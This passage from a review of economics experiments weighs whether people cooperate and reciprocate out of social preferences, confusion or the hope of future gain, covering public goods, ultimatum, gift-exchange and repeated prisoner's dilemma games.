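The public goods game is harder to understand. When a unit contributed returns 0.4, a player loses 0.6 by contributing it, whatever the others do. But he may think that he earns more by contributing as long as the others contribute too. Researchers test for conditional cooperation, which means cooperating if others do, by asking each subject to fill in a table of how much he would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) used a version of this method in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* and classified a quarter of their subjects as "strong" conditional cooperators.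 But a selfish player who wrongly believes that he earns the most by matching the others would fill in the table the same way. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) warns against mistaking such confusion for conditional cooperation.

Experimenters can detect confusion by replacing the other players with computers and telling the subject they have done so. No other person gains from his contribution, so kindness to the other players can't explain it. Houser and Kurzban used this design in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West later combined it with the contribution table in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016). Many of their subjects "conditionally cooperated" with computers, and these subjects were more likely to misunderstand the game. Burton-Chellew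 and his colleagues found no group of people who both understood the game and wanted to help the others.

Confusion could also explain why contributions usually fall over repeated rounds, as confused players gradually learn that contributing loses them money. Advocates of conditional cooperation say instead that cooperators become disappointed with free-riders and stop contributing. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) tested these explanations against each other by varying whether players saw their groupmates' contributions or their own earnings. Among 616 participants in Switzerland, seeing their own earnings drove the decline.

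The two accounts also make different predictions about how fast contributions fall. A player learns more easily from his earnings when they depend heavily on his own choice. He loses 0.6 on a contributed unit that returns 0.4 to him, but only 0.2 on one that returns 0.8, and he may not notice the smaller loss when the others' contributions vary from round to round. Burton-Chellew and West's *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* compared 237 published games and found that contributions fell faster when players had more influence over their own payoffs.

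Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, tried to remove confusion through training. Subjects had to answer ten control questions correctly, with feedback, before they could begin. Wang and colleagues then asked them how much a player should contribute to maximise his own benefit in a one-shot game if the others contributed 30. By this measure, 2.5% of subjects in one study and 4% in the other misunderstood the game. The trained subjects still gave more when playing with people than with computers, which the researchers took as evidence of social preferences.

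Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of subjects in the second study failed a different question, which Burton-Chellew and colleagues had used earlier. It asks whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a given round depends on what the others contribute, and the correct answer is no. Wang and colleagues considered the question not directly relevant, but Strømland and colleagues reply that anyone who understands the game should answer both questions correctly. A subject might know that his best contribution is 0 when the others give 30, and still think that his choice can influence theirs within the same round.

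Strømland and colleagues also cite a study of 2,042 people by Fosgaard and others, in which about 40% incorrectly answered a question similar to Wang's, even though they had passed a quiz. Confusion was linked to whether subjects appeared to be conditional cooperators. Wang and colleagues found no such link, but they looked for one among only 72 subjects.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues can't show that the training reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. Fosgaard and Wengström also note that the trained subjects gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to social norms. That is possible, but giving to people could then come as much from habit as from a wish to return kindness. Wang and colleagues'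 *Reply to Strømland et al.* maintains that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for future experiments, but it leaves open how many people in the earlier ones were confused.

The best evidence against the confusion account may be a simpler experiment by Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*. They told some subjects which strategies maximised individual and group income. This had no statistically significant effect on contribution tables, actual contributions or what subjects expected of others. If people contributed mainly because they didn't know what paid best, telling them should have changed what they contributed, unless they failed to take it in.

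Researchers have probably counted some confused people as conditional cooperators, though it's unclear how many. Confusion is much less of a problem for the evidence from punishment, because a subject who spends 1 unit to take 3 from a free-rider can see that he has one unit less, even if he doesn't understand the incentives in the contribution stage.

### Contributions that ignore the benefits

A large experiment raises a different problem for inferring motives from one-time contributions. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, ran two studies with 2,232 participants in total. In the main study, groups of four played a public goods game once, with a return of either 0.4 or 0.8 on each contributed unit.

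When each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player in a group of four, the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. When the return is 0.8, he loses 0.2 and they gain 2.4. An altruist who values a unit of the others' money *a* times as much as his own contributes if *a* is at least 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 in the first case, but only 0.2/2.4 ≈ 0.08 in the second. The threshold for inequity aversion also falls. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player who expects everyone else to contribute fully will do the same if β, his dislike of being ahead, is at least 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

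Both models therefore suggest that many more people should contribute at the higher return. But people still contributed between 40% and 50% of their starting money on average. When Struwe and colleagues doubled the return and left the starting money the same, contributions fell by 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to 5.0. When they also halved the starting money, contributions rose by 4.7 points. Neither change was statistically significant. In earlier experiments with repeated decisions, comparable increases in the return had raised first-round contributions by 17 to 30 points.

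The main study tested British adults and Austrian students, some online and some in a laboratory, and found no significant effect in any sample. The second study, in which people outside the group of contributors also benefited, found the same lack of response.

Conditional cooperation could explain the result. People's expectations of what others would give hardly changed, so someone who matched those expectations would hardly have changed their own contribution. But conditional cooperation doesn't explain why people didn't expect others to respond to a much better return. A rule of thumb such as "give about half" would explain both the contributions and the expectations, and so would confusion about how the game works. None of these explanations requires people to weigh what they give up against the good it does.

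In earlier experiments with one-time prisoner's dilemmas, people did cooperate more when mutual cooperation paid better. Perhaps the trade-off is clearer when people choose between two options than when they choose any amount from 0 to 100. Either way, results from one of these games may not hold for the other.

### Do subjects expect no consequences?

Experimenters try to remove any prospect of future gain by keeping players anonymous and matching them only once. Players may still doubt that they are anonymous, or unknowingly act on habits formed in repeated dealings.

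*Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* compared public ultimatum games, in which a refusal could affect the responder's reputation, with private ones, in which it couldn't. Responders rejected significantly more unfair offers in public, so concern for reputation matters. But they also rejected some in private, which suggests reputation isn't the whole explanation.

*Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* describes a single-round public goods game in Namibian villages. Some players sat with the three other members of their group, while others knew only that their partners were among 11 people in the room. Players who sat with their group contributed less. If villagers had contributed out of a vague sense that their neighbours might repay them, knowing who would benefit should, if anything, have led them to contribute more. Because contributions were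 confidential in both cases, though, the experiment doesn't show what people would do if their neighbours could find out how much they gave.

### If the motive isn't gain, is it reciprocity?

A responder might understand the game, expect no consequences and still refuse 2 out of 10. The earlier experiments with computer-chosen offers suggest that such responders often care about who made the offer as well as the inequality. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues argue that even a responder who cares about both could refuse the offer without trying to punish anyone.

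*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports experiments with the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses an offer loses his own share but the proposer keeps his. Refusing therefore doesn't punish the proposer, and it makes the outcome more unequal. Still, 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. The refusal rate was about the same in a private version of the impunity game, in which responders couldn't communicate their anger to the proposer.

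If those responders would also have refused in the ultimatum game, around half of ultimatum rejections may not be intended to hurt the proposer. The other half seem to depend on what happens to him. Responders in this second group may want to punish him or to prevent an unequal outcome, and the comparison can't separate these motives because refusing an ultimatum offer does both.

In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012), Yamagishi and his colleagues challenged the idea that people reject unfair offers and return favours out of the same preference for fairness. If that were so, people who do one should tend to do the other. The researchers had the same people play the ultimatum game, the dictator game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. Rejecting unfair offers was unrelated to helpful behaviour in the other games, including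 returning money in the trust game. The researchers concluded from what participants said afterwards that responders reject unfair offers to avoid having an inferior status imposed on them.

The missing correlation shows that a refusal doesn't identify someone who also returns favours. The refusal could still be negative reciprocity, since a person could resent unfairness without feeling much gratitude. The impunity game is stronger evidence against that interpretation. Fehr and Schmidt define reciprocity as answering hostile acts with hostility, and a responder who privately gives up his own money while the proposer keeps everything isn't being hostile to anyone.

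Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that people want to punish. In a study by de Quervain and colleagues that Fehr and Schmidt describe, investors in a trust game could punish trustees who had betrayed them. Each punishment point cost the investor $1 and the trustee $2 in one condition, cost only the trustee in another, and was symbolic in a third. The dorsal striatum, which helps process rewards, was more active when punishment took money from the trustee than when it was symbolic, even if the investor had to pay.

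Among investors who punished as much as they could when it was free, those with more activity in the caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in processing rewards, spent more on punishment when they had to pay for it. This suggests that people punish because they expect satisfaction from it. That fits revenge well, but people might feel the same satisfaction from recovering their pride.

In *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, Jiménez-Buedo (2026) criticises researchers for describing these games as measures of generosity, altruism, fairness or sensitivity to norms, often without defining any of these terms. If "generosity" means only whatever people do in the dictator game, calling them generous doesn't explain their behaviour. She recommends using the games to test hypotheses rather than to measure preferences. On this view, comparing two versions of a game, such as one with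 a human proposer and one with a computer, provides fairly good evidence for reciprocity, while a rejection rate alone provides much weaker evidence.

### Are rewarders and punishers the same people?

Definitions of strong reciprocity that require both rewarding and punishing assume that the same people tend to do both. Yamagishi's results suggest otherwise, as do larger studies with other games.

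Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, collected decisions from more than 1,400 people. Those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others and to cooperate again later, but they were no more likely than anyone else to punish people for breaking norms. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the missing link with punishment, because it should also have hidden the correlations among the cooperation games. This helps to answer the objection that Yamagishi could have missed a real correlation because single choices are noisy measures of character.

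Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, sorted people into conditional cooperators and free-riders, then had them play a one-shot public goods game. Free-riders cooperated only when others could punish them, as one would expect of selfish people. But when they could punish others, they did so about as much as the conditional cooperators. A selfish person has no reason to pay for punishment in a one-shot game, so these free-riders were not selfish in every respect. They also weren't upholding a norm that they followed themselves.

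Exceptional kindness doesn't seem to make people punish more. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found that people who had given a kidney to a stranger rejected unfair ultimatum offers no more often than a comparison group did.

Survey answers also separate the two tendencies. The SOEP, a long-running German household survey, measures reciprocity with six questions, and the answers fall into two groups, one for returning favours and one for returning harms. These answers are weaker evidence than choices with real money, because people can say they would take revenge without paying for it. The question isn't entirely settled, since Egloff, Richter and Schmukle responded to Yamagishi in 2013 with a comment titled *Need for conclusive evidence that positive and negative reciprocity are unrelated*.

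In two earlier ultimatum experiments, people who offered more as proposers also tended to demand more as responders. This seems to point the other way, suggesting that punishers are kinder, but caution could also explain the correlation. An ultimatum offer is partly a guess about what the other person will reject, and someone who would refuse a low offer himself may expect others to refuse it too, and so offer more.

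Two unrelated tendencies will occur together in some people by chance. Suppose 50% of people return favours at a cost and 60% punish at a cost. If the two are independent, 30% of people do both, 20% only reward, 30% only punish and 20% do neither. The strictest definitions of strong reciprocity would cover the 30% who do both, but these people would have two separate dispositions. Knowing that someone had returned a favour would not help predict whether they would punish. Fehr and Schmidt's looser usage covers the 80% who do at least one, and doesn't require the two tendencies to go together.

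## Experiments that compare the same game with and without a future

Researchers have people play the same game with and without a future to measure how much of the reciprocity in longer relationships depends on the hope of later gain. One-shot experiments don't measure this, because they only show how many people return favours and harms when they have nothing more to gain.

### Why changing partners does not isolate the motive

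In the simplest comparison, some people play repeatedly with the same partner while others get a new partner each time. People usually cooperate more with a fixed partner, as they did in Fehr and Gächter's public goods experiment. Reuben and Suetens list similar results from bribery, trust, gift-exchange and prisoner's dilemma games, although Andreoni found the opposite in 1988.

Extra cooperation with fixed partners can reflect weak reciprocity, since only they can reward it later, but it can also arise because people expect different contributions from partners and strangers. Suppose three members of a group of four are selfish, and each contributes 12 units if the group will stay together and 4 if it won't. The fourth is a conditional cooperator, who contributes whatever he expects the others to contribute on average. If he predicts them correctly, he also gives 12 to partners and 4 to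 strangers. An observer who attributed the whole drop to lost incentives would count four strategic players instead of three.

The error could be even larger. If all four were conditional cooperators but each wrongly believed the others were selfish, contributions could fall just as far even though nobody was acting for later gain.

The more informative experiments concentrate on second movers, who have already seen their partner's move. If a second mover returns a favour when the game will continue but not when it is about to end, pessimism about the partner's current move can't explain the difference.

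### Responders with a visible record

In *The nature of human altruism*, Fehr and Fischbacher report an ultimatum experiment in which responders faced a series of different proposers. Proposers could see which offers the responder had previously accepted and rejected in one condition but not in the other. Slightly more than 80% of responders raised the lowest offer they would accept when proposers could see their record.

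A visible record gives even a selfish responder a reason to refuse, because later proposers may then offer him more. But the 80% is not an estimate of how many people are purely selfish, because the same person can refuse out of both anger and self-interest. Someone who would angrily refuse 2 from a proposer who knows nothing about him may also refuse 3 once a tough reputation is worth having. The rise in his threshold reflects only self-interest, while the offers he refuses when nobody can see his record are evidence of strong reciprocity.

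### Gift exchange with the same employer

In *Reputation and Reciprocity*, Gächter and Falk (2002) made a similar comparison for positive reciprocity. They had 116 students in Vienna play ten rounds of a gift-exchange game. Sixty were in the one-shot treatment and never met the same partner twice. The other 56 were in the repeated treatment and knew they would keep one partner for all ten rounds.

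A firm offered a wage w between 20 and 120, and the worker then chose an effort e between 0.1 and 1. The firm earned (120 − w)e, and the worker earned his wage minus a fixed cost of 20 and an effort cost that ranged from 0 to 18.

In the one-shot treatment, firms earned 19.4 on average and workers 35.3. If everyone were selfish, firms would offer a wage of 21, workers would choose an effort of 0.1, and firms would earn 9.9 and workers 1. Higher wages brought more effort in both treatments, but an extra 10 units of wage went with about 0.11 more effort in the repeated treatment, compared with 0.07 in the one-shot treatment. Average wages were similar, so workers in the repeated treatment weren't simply responding to better pay.

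In the last round, effort in the repeated treatment dropped sharply. Wages did not fall significantly, so workers were reacting to losing the chance of future wages, not to worse treatment. But effort fell only to about the one-shot average of 0.41, not to 0.1. Gächter and Falk conclude that a majority of workers in both treatments were genuine reciprocators, and that some selfish workers imitated them as long as it was profitable.

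Averages alone can't show how many workers were of each kind. An average effort of 0.41 could mean that everyone gave moderate effort, or that about a third of workers gave full effort and the rest gave the minimum. Gächter and Falk therefore also classified individual workers. They counted workers as reciprocal if their effort tended to rise with the wage, even if it rose only a little.

### Asking the same person about both cases

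Reuben and Suetens observed how the same person played with and without the prospect of future rounds. Their experiment at Tilburg University used a sequential prisoner's dilemma with 180 subjects, 60 of them in the main treatment. Each pair stayed together, and after every round the game continued with probability δ = 0.60. Defecting against a cooperator paid 33, mutual cooperation 22, mutual defection 15, and cooperating with a defector 10.

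Players in the main treatment made their choices before they knew whether the round was the last. The first mover made one choice in case the game continued and another in case it ended. The second mover made four, because he could also respond differently to cooperation and defection. The computer then revealed whether the game was over and carried out the choices that applied. Each player learned only what his partner had done, not what the partner would have done otherwise.

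The table gives the share of each strategy among second movers. The names of the main strategies come from Reuben and Suetens. C means cooperate and D means defect.

| Strategy | Game continues: reply to C | Game continues: reply to D | Last round: reply to C | Last round: reply to D | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | D | D | D | D | 44% |
| Reputation building | C | D | D | D | 33% |
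| Strong reciprocity | C | D | C | D | 6% |
| Reciprocity in the last round only | D | D | C | D | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | C | C | C | C | 5% |
| Unconditional cooperation until the last round, then reciprocity | C | C | C | D | 3% |
| All others | | | | | 4% |

Reputation building was more than five times as common as strong reciprocity. It also accounted for 57% of second movers' cooperative acts, compared with 14% for strong reciprocity and 17% for unconditional cooperation.

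But the 6% is a strict measure, because it requires a particular answer to all four questions. Anyone who repays cooperation in the last round gives up 11 points they can't expect to get back, whatever they would do in other rounds. The strategies that include this choice add up to 21%. Some of these people would also have cooperated with a defector, so they may be altruists, but 16% repaid cooperation and punished defection by withholding their own cooperation in the last round. Fehr and Schmidt's definition concerns behaviour in one-shot interactions, so the 16% is arguably closer to what they mean than the 6%.

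The people who reciprocated only in the last round oddly did the reverse of what a selfish player would do. Perhaps they trusted a partner's kindness only once the partner could no longer gain favours in later rounds. They may also have been confused. The main treatment had only 30 second movers, so 6% is about two people.

Two control treatments suggest that asking about both cases at once did not distort the answers much. In one, players knew before each round whether it was the last, and 27% of second movers were willing to repay cooperation in the last round. In the other, second movers also saw the first mover's choice before making their own, and 13% repaid cooperation in the last round, but only eight of them had a cooperative first mover in that round. The differences between treatments were not statistically significant.

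### Why a few reciprocators are enough

Players who know each other to be selfish can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least (33 − 22)/(33 − 15) ≈ 0.61. Reuben and Suetens deliberately set δ just below this threshold, so a selfish second mover had a reason to cooperate only if he thought the first mover might be a reciprocator, as in the argument by Kreps and colleagues.

Suppose a fraction α of first movers are strong reciprocators, who cooperate even in the last round if the second mover has cooperated so far. The others are selfish and cooperate until the last round, as long as the second mover does, then defect. On average, the game has 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 rounds before the last.

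A reputation builder earns 22 in each of those rounds. In the last round he defects, which earns him 33 against a reciprocator and 15 against a selfish partner. His expected total is

1.5 × 22 + 33α + 15(1 − α) = 48 + 18α.

Now suppose the second mover always defects. With probability 0.6 the first round isn't the last, so he earns 33 in it and 15 in each later round, when the first mover no longer cooperates. With probability 0.4 the first round is also the last, and he earns 15 + 18α. Averaged over both cases, he can expect 1.5 later rounds, so his expected total is

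0.6 × 33 + 1.5 × 15 + 0.4 × (15 + 18α) = 48.3 + 7.2α.

Reputation building is at least as good when 48 + 18α ≥ 48.3 + 7.2α, which means α ≥ 0.3/10.8 ≈ 0.028. So it can be worthwhile even if only 2.8% of first movers are strong reciprocators. In the experiment, 14% of first movers' strategies were to cooperate whether or not the round was the last.

The 2.8% figure depends heavily on δ. Because 0.60 is so close to the threshold, a selfish second mover who builds a reputation gives up only 0.3 points out of about 48, even if no reciprocators exist. With a δ of 0.4, at least 35% of first movers would have to be reciprocators. The result therefore does not show that a tiny minority of reciprocators can generally support cooperation in short games.

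Reuben and Suetens also calculated that, against the first movers in their experiment, unconditional defection would have earned 48.1 points and reputation building 48.0. The one-third of second movers who built reputations therefore gained or lost almost nothing by it, so their choice is little evidence of how carefully they calculated.

### What first movers expected

Of first movers' strategies, 42% were to cooperate if the game continued and defect if it ended. These first movers weren't necessarily selfish, since they may have expected second movers not to repay them. A first mover who cooperates in the last round gets 22 if the second mover repays him and 10 if he doesn't, while defecting earns at least 15. Cooperating therefore earns more on average only if the chance of repayment is above 5/12, or about 42%. The actual chance was 21%, so even a first mover who wanted to cooperate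 with a trustworthy partner had good reason to be wary.

Cooperation was 33 percentage points lower in the last round than in continuing rounds, and Reuben and Suetens used the elicited strategies to break down this fall. First movers who anticipated defection accounted for 18.6 points, and second movers who had been cooperating strategically accounted for 13.6. Less than one point came from second movers responding to the first movers' defection. More than half of the fall therefore came from first movers' expectations, and a simple comparison of cooperation rates would not have separated this from the effect of second movers losing their incentive to cooperate.

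### Reciprocating for a future that doesn't pay

In their later experiment, *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, experienced second movers sometimes chose to reciprocate in the first round and defect in the second, although this always lost money. This made up 19% of their strategies in one version and 6% in the other.

Second movers played the game once and then 15 more times with randomly chosen partners. By the end, plans to reciprocate and then defect were slightly more common. The size of the possible loss helps to explain the difference between the two versions. Under the most favourable beliefs about the first mover, the plan meant losing 0.5 points when mutual cooperation was worth 37, and 7.5 points when it was worth 30.

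However, random error doesn't explain the pattern well. Reuben and Suetens note that, given how first movers behaved, defecting first and reciprocating in the second round would have earned more than the reverse, yet only 3% of strategies took that form. Second movers seem to have favoured cooperating while a future remained. One possible reason is the rule of thumb for building a reputation mentioned earlier.

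Reuben and Suetens also suggest that some second movers may have had weak social preferences, such as a mild dislike of being ahead. For example, suppose the first mover has cooperated and the second mover has β = 0.2 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. If the second mover defects, he earns 50 and the first mover earns 9, which is worth 50 − 0.2 × 41 = 41.8 to him. If he cooperates, he gets 37, so he defects in the second round.

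Cooperating in the first round leaves him the same 4.8 worse off. If it persuades the first mover to cooperate again, he can get 41.8 in the second round instead of 25. There is a second round half the time, so the expected gain is 8.4, and he cooperates. When mutual cooperation pays only 30, cooperating leaves him 11.8 worse off, and he defects in the first round. His concern for the other player is too weak on its own to make him repay a favour, but it makes building a reputation worthwhile when doing so would otherwise lose him money.

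This account fits the difference between 19% and 6%, but not the behaviour of those who reciprocated in both rounds. Doing so requires a β of at least 0.32 in the version that paid 37 and at least 0.49 in the version that paid 30. Fewer people should therefore have reciprocated in both rounds of the second version, but the share was 14% in both versions.

Experienced second movers were willing to repay cooperation in the second and final round 19% of the time in each version, close to the 21% in the earlier experiment. But experienced first movers cooperated in only 5% to 9% of rounds, so second movers seldom had to carry out these plans and gave up little by making them.

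### Exchanging favours in a veto game

Cabral and colleagues studied a game in which doing a favour means accepting a loss. In each round, a computer proposes a payoff between −100 and 100 for each of two players. One payoff may be negative, but the two never add up to less than zero. If both players approve, they receive the proposed amounts, and if either vetoes, both get nothing. Over many rounds, both players can gain if each accepts small losses when the other would gain.

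The 2011 version of the study had 132 subjects, who each played ten such games. Every game lasted at least six rounds and then continued with probability 0.8 after each further round. Depending on the treatment, subjects either kept the same partner for all ten games or changed partners between games. In half the treatments, the experimenters announced the last round of a game before subjects played it.

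Subjects who changed partners between games accepted 11.2% of proposals that would cost them money when they knew a round was the last, compared with 19.4% in earlier rounds. This drop would be expected if they had made some of their earlier sacrifices in the hope of later favours. Subjects who went on to play the next game with the same partner showed no such drop, accepting 24.1% in announced last rounds and 22.5% in earlier ones.

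Cabral and colleagues then tested which variables predicted each person's decisions. They classed 74.2% of subjects as strictly selfish, because only their own gain or loss affected their decisions. Another 19.2% also considered how much their partner would gain, and 3.7% considered how kind the partner had been. The kindness measure rose when a partner accepted large losses and fell when he refused small ones.

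Someone who accepts any loss smaller than 10 and ignores everything else counts as selfish, even though a selfish person would accept no loss in a last round. The last-round acceptance rate was still more than half the earlier rate, so the prospect of future gain doesn't explain all the sacrifices. Those made in the last round could have come from altruism, habit or mistakes as well as from gratitude.

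The low figure for kindness also depends on how one measures it. In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) describe the test as rejecting one specific model of backward-looking reciprocity. In the published version of their own paper (2014), Cabral and colleagues report "a more subtle way in which past kindness affects behavior". Among one group of subjects who kept their partners, those whose partners were kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five. But accepting larger losses may also be worthwhile if it encourages a generous partner to be generous again, so this result doesn't show that gratitude was the reason.

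### Do generous people cooperate more?

Dreber and colleagues had 278 subjects play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and then, in a dictator game, divide $6 between themselves and someone in a later experiment. If social preferences explain why some people cooperate more than others in a repeated game, those who give more as dictators should cooperate more too.

After each round, the dilemma continued with probability 7/8. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave his partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. With probability 1/8, the computer reversed a player's move, and his partner saw only the reversed one. Without these errors, cooperation would have been an equilibrium even with a benefit of 3, because the ratio of cost to benefit, 2/3, is below the continuation probability of 7/8. With the errors, constant defection was the only equilibrium in that treatment, but the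 other three had equilibria with some cooperation.

Subjects who gave generously in a dictator game cooperated more than others only in the treatment where cooperation was not an equilibrium. In the other treatments, subjects who gave nothing were, if anything, less likely than generous ones to always defect. In a questionnaire, a large majority of subjects rated their own long-term earnings as a more important reason to cooperate than helping their partner, doing the right thing or not upsetting the partner.

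This is good evidence that altruism has little to do with who cooperates when cooperation pays, but it is weaker evidence about strong reciprocity. In the dictator game, the recipient has done nothing for the dictator, so a strong reciprocator may give nothing there and still return every favour in the prisoner's dilemma. Dreber and colleagues also tested whether Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion could explain their subjects' strategies. It did no better than assuming that people maximise their earnings, and they acknowledge that it leaves out reciprocity.

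The treatment in which generosity did matter resembles the games Reuben and Suetens chose, where two players known to be selfish could not sustain cooperation. Motives other than gain should be easiest to detect in such games, so reputation building could account for an even larger share of cooperation in games with a longer future than it did in their Tilburg experiment.

### When the second meeting comes as a surprise

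These results leave open whether the prospect of future gain adds to people's willingness to return favours or weakens it. *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?* (Johnsen and Kvaløy, 2014) tested this with a trust game at the University of Stavanger.

In the first part, each sender played with four responders in turn. Both players began each round with 100 units, and the experimenters tripled whatever the sender sent. In the second part, each sender played with the same four responders again, and everyone saw what had happened the first time. Of the 196 subjects, 102 knew from the start that they would meet the same partners twice. The other 94 knew only that the experiment had a second part, and learned what it involved after finishing the first.

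Johnsen and Kvaløy count a pair as cooperating if the sender sent something and the responder returned more than the sender had sent.

| | Subjects knew they would meet again | Second meeting was a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that cooperated in the first part | 72% | 47% |
| Pairs that cooperated in both parts | 26% | 35% |
| Trusted responders who returned more than the sender sent, first part | 73% | 53% |
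| Trusted responders who returned more than the sender sent, second part | 34% | 62% |
| Average return to senders who trusted, second part | −22% | +28% |

As expected, more pairs cooperated in the first part when they knew they would meet again. But the second part was the last meeting for both groups, and many responders who had been building a reputation then kept the money. Trusted responders were much more likely to repay in the second part if that meeting had come as a surprise.

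Some of this difference comes from better information. If the second meeting is a surprise, a responder's first choice shows what he does when he expects no reward. Senders can then trust the people who repaid them and avoid the rest. When a second meeting is certain, selfish responders repay as well, and senders can't tell them apart from people who would have repaid anyway. Senders seem to have understood this, because the same repayment in the first part led them to send more in the second if the second meeting had been a surprise than if it had been certain.

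More pairs cooperated in both parts when the second meeting was a surprise, and better information about responders can't explain this. Suppose half of responders always repay and the other half repay only when it pays later. If the second meeting is a surprise, senders who trust at first learn which type they have met, and 50% of pairs cooperate twice. If everyone expects the second meeting, selfish responders repay once and then keep the money, so the share is still 50%. In Johnsen and Kvaløy's model, a known future may increase this share but can never reduce it. In the experiment, the share was nine percentage points lower with a known future than with a surprise second meeting.

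They conclude that strategic incentives can crowd out reciprocity. Senders may be less willing to reward a repayment that could have been tactical, or responders may care less about being trustworthy when nobody would believe them. The experiment could not separate these explanations. The evidence is also fairly weak, since the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and each person belonged to four of the pairs. The finding goes further than that of the earlier experiment by Stanca and colleagues, in which people repaid non-strategic gifts only slightly more.

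### Why the shares are lower than in one-shot games

Studies of one-shot games typically class 40% to 60% of people as reciprocal. Estimates from the experiments with a future range from about 4% to more than half.

| Experiment | Who counts as reciprocal | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cabral and colleagues | Subjects who took a partner's past kindness into account | 3.7% |
| Reuben and Suetens, first experiment | Second movers who reciprocated in every round, including the last | 6% |
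| Reuben and Suetens, later experiment | Second movers who reciprocated in both rounds | 14% |
| Reuben and Suetens, both experiments | Second movers who repaid cooperation in the last round | 19–21% |
| Johnsen and Kvaløy, second meeting known | Trusted responders who returned more than the sender sent in the second part | 34% |
| Johnsen and Kvaløy, second meeting a surprise | The same | 62% |
| Gächter and Falk | Workers who gave more effort for higher wages | A majority |

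Part of the gap comes from differences in what counts as reciprocity. In a gift-exchange game, a worker who raises his effort from 0.1 to 0.3 when his wage doubles may count as reciprocal. A second mover in the prisoner's dilemma can't reciprocate partially. He must either give up a third of his payoff, falling from 33 to 22, or count as someone who doesn't return favours. A responder in the trust game can return slightly more than a third of what he received, end up with much more than the sender, and still count as trustworthy.

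The experiments also differ in how much a player gives up to help the other. In the first experiment by Reuben and Suetens, a second mover gives up 11 points to give his partner 12. In Gächter and Falk's experiment, a worker on a wage of 60 who raises his effort from 0.1 to 0.2 gives up 1 and earns his firm 6. People who care only mildly about repaying others might raise their effort but not give up the 11 points. However, this difference doesn't seem to explain everything. In the later prisoner's dilemma, a second mover gave up 13 points to give 28 in one version and 20 to give 21 in the other. In both versions, 19% of experienced second movers repaid cooperation in the final round.

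People may also feel less grateful to a partner who had selfish reasons to be kind in every round before the last. Johnsen and Kvaløy's figures of 34% and 62% suggest that this effect could be large, even if some of the difference comes from better choices about whom to trust. If so, a last round is not equivalent to a one-shot game, and last-round figures understate how many people would return a favour from a stranger.

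Small samples add more uncertainty. If six of 30 second movers repay cooperation in the last round, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from roughly 8% to 39%. The true share in this game could therefore be close to 40%, but it is unlikely to be 50%.

A future can't fully explain the gap, because Gächter and Falk found a majority of genuine reciprocators in a repeated game too. The type of game seems to matter at least as much. A direct test would have people play Reuben and Suetens's prisoner's dilemma exactly once, with the same payoffs, and compare second movers' choices with those in an announced last round. Their two experiments did not include this treatment.

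The comparison with one-shot games also covers only returned favours, because none of the shares in the table measure how many people would pay to return a harm. Among the experiments with and without a future described here, only Fehr and Fischbacher's ultimatum game involves paying to return a harm, and its 80% is the share of people who became tougher when a reputation was at stake.

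## Could one-shot reciprocity be a product of repeated interaction?

Experiments suggest that some people return favours and harms even when they expect to gain nothing, but not how people came to be like this. One possibility is that the disposition evolved because it paid in long relationships, and that people now carry it into encounters where it doesn't pay. This is the mismatch argument:

1. During most of human evolution, people lived in small groups and usually dealt with others they would meet again.
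2. Anyone who treated a lasting relationship as a single encounter lost more than someone who made the opposite mistake.
3. Natural selection therefore favoured people who returned favours and harms even when another meeting seemed unlikely.
4. People still have this disposition, so they reciprocate in a laboratory even after an experimenter tells them that they will not meet again.

The argument would also apply to a traveller's tip in a restaurant abroad, an example from *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive*. Before rejecting the argument in *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) add that belonging to the same group may trigger the disposition, because our ancestors usually met members of their own group again.

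Qirko (2021), in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, sorts researchers roughly into two camps. One believes that humans evolved a capacity for genuine altruism and emphasises competition between groups. The other explains cooperation through the decisions of individuals. Burnham and Johnson, who belong to the second camp, argue in *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation* (2005) that strong reciprocity is nothing new, is maladaptive, and evolved through selection among individuals. Hagen and Hammerstein, in *Game theory and human evolution* (2006), criticise the idea that competition between cultures spread concern for others, and conclude that the experiments instead reveal limits in how economists and biologists model the mind. Trivers also criticised the newer theories in a 2004 review.

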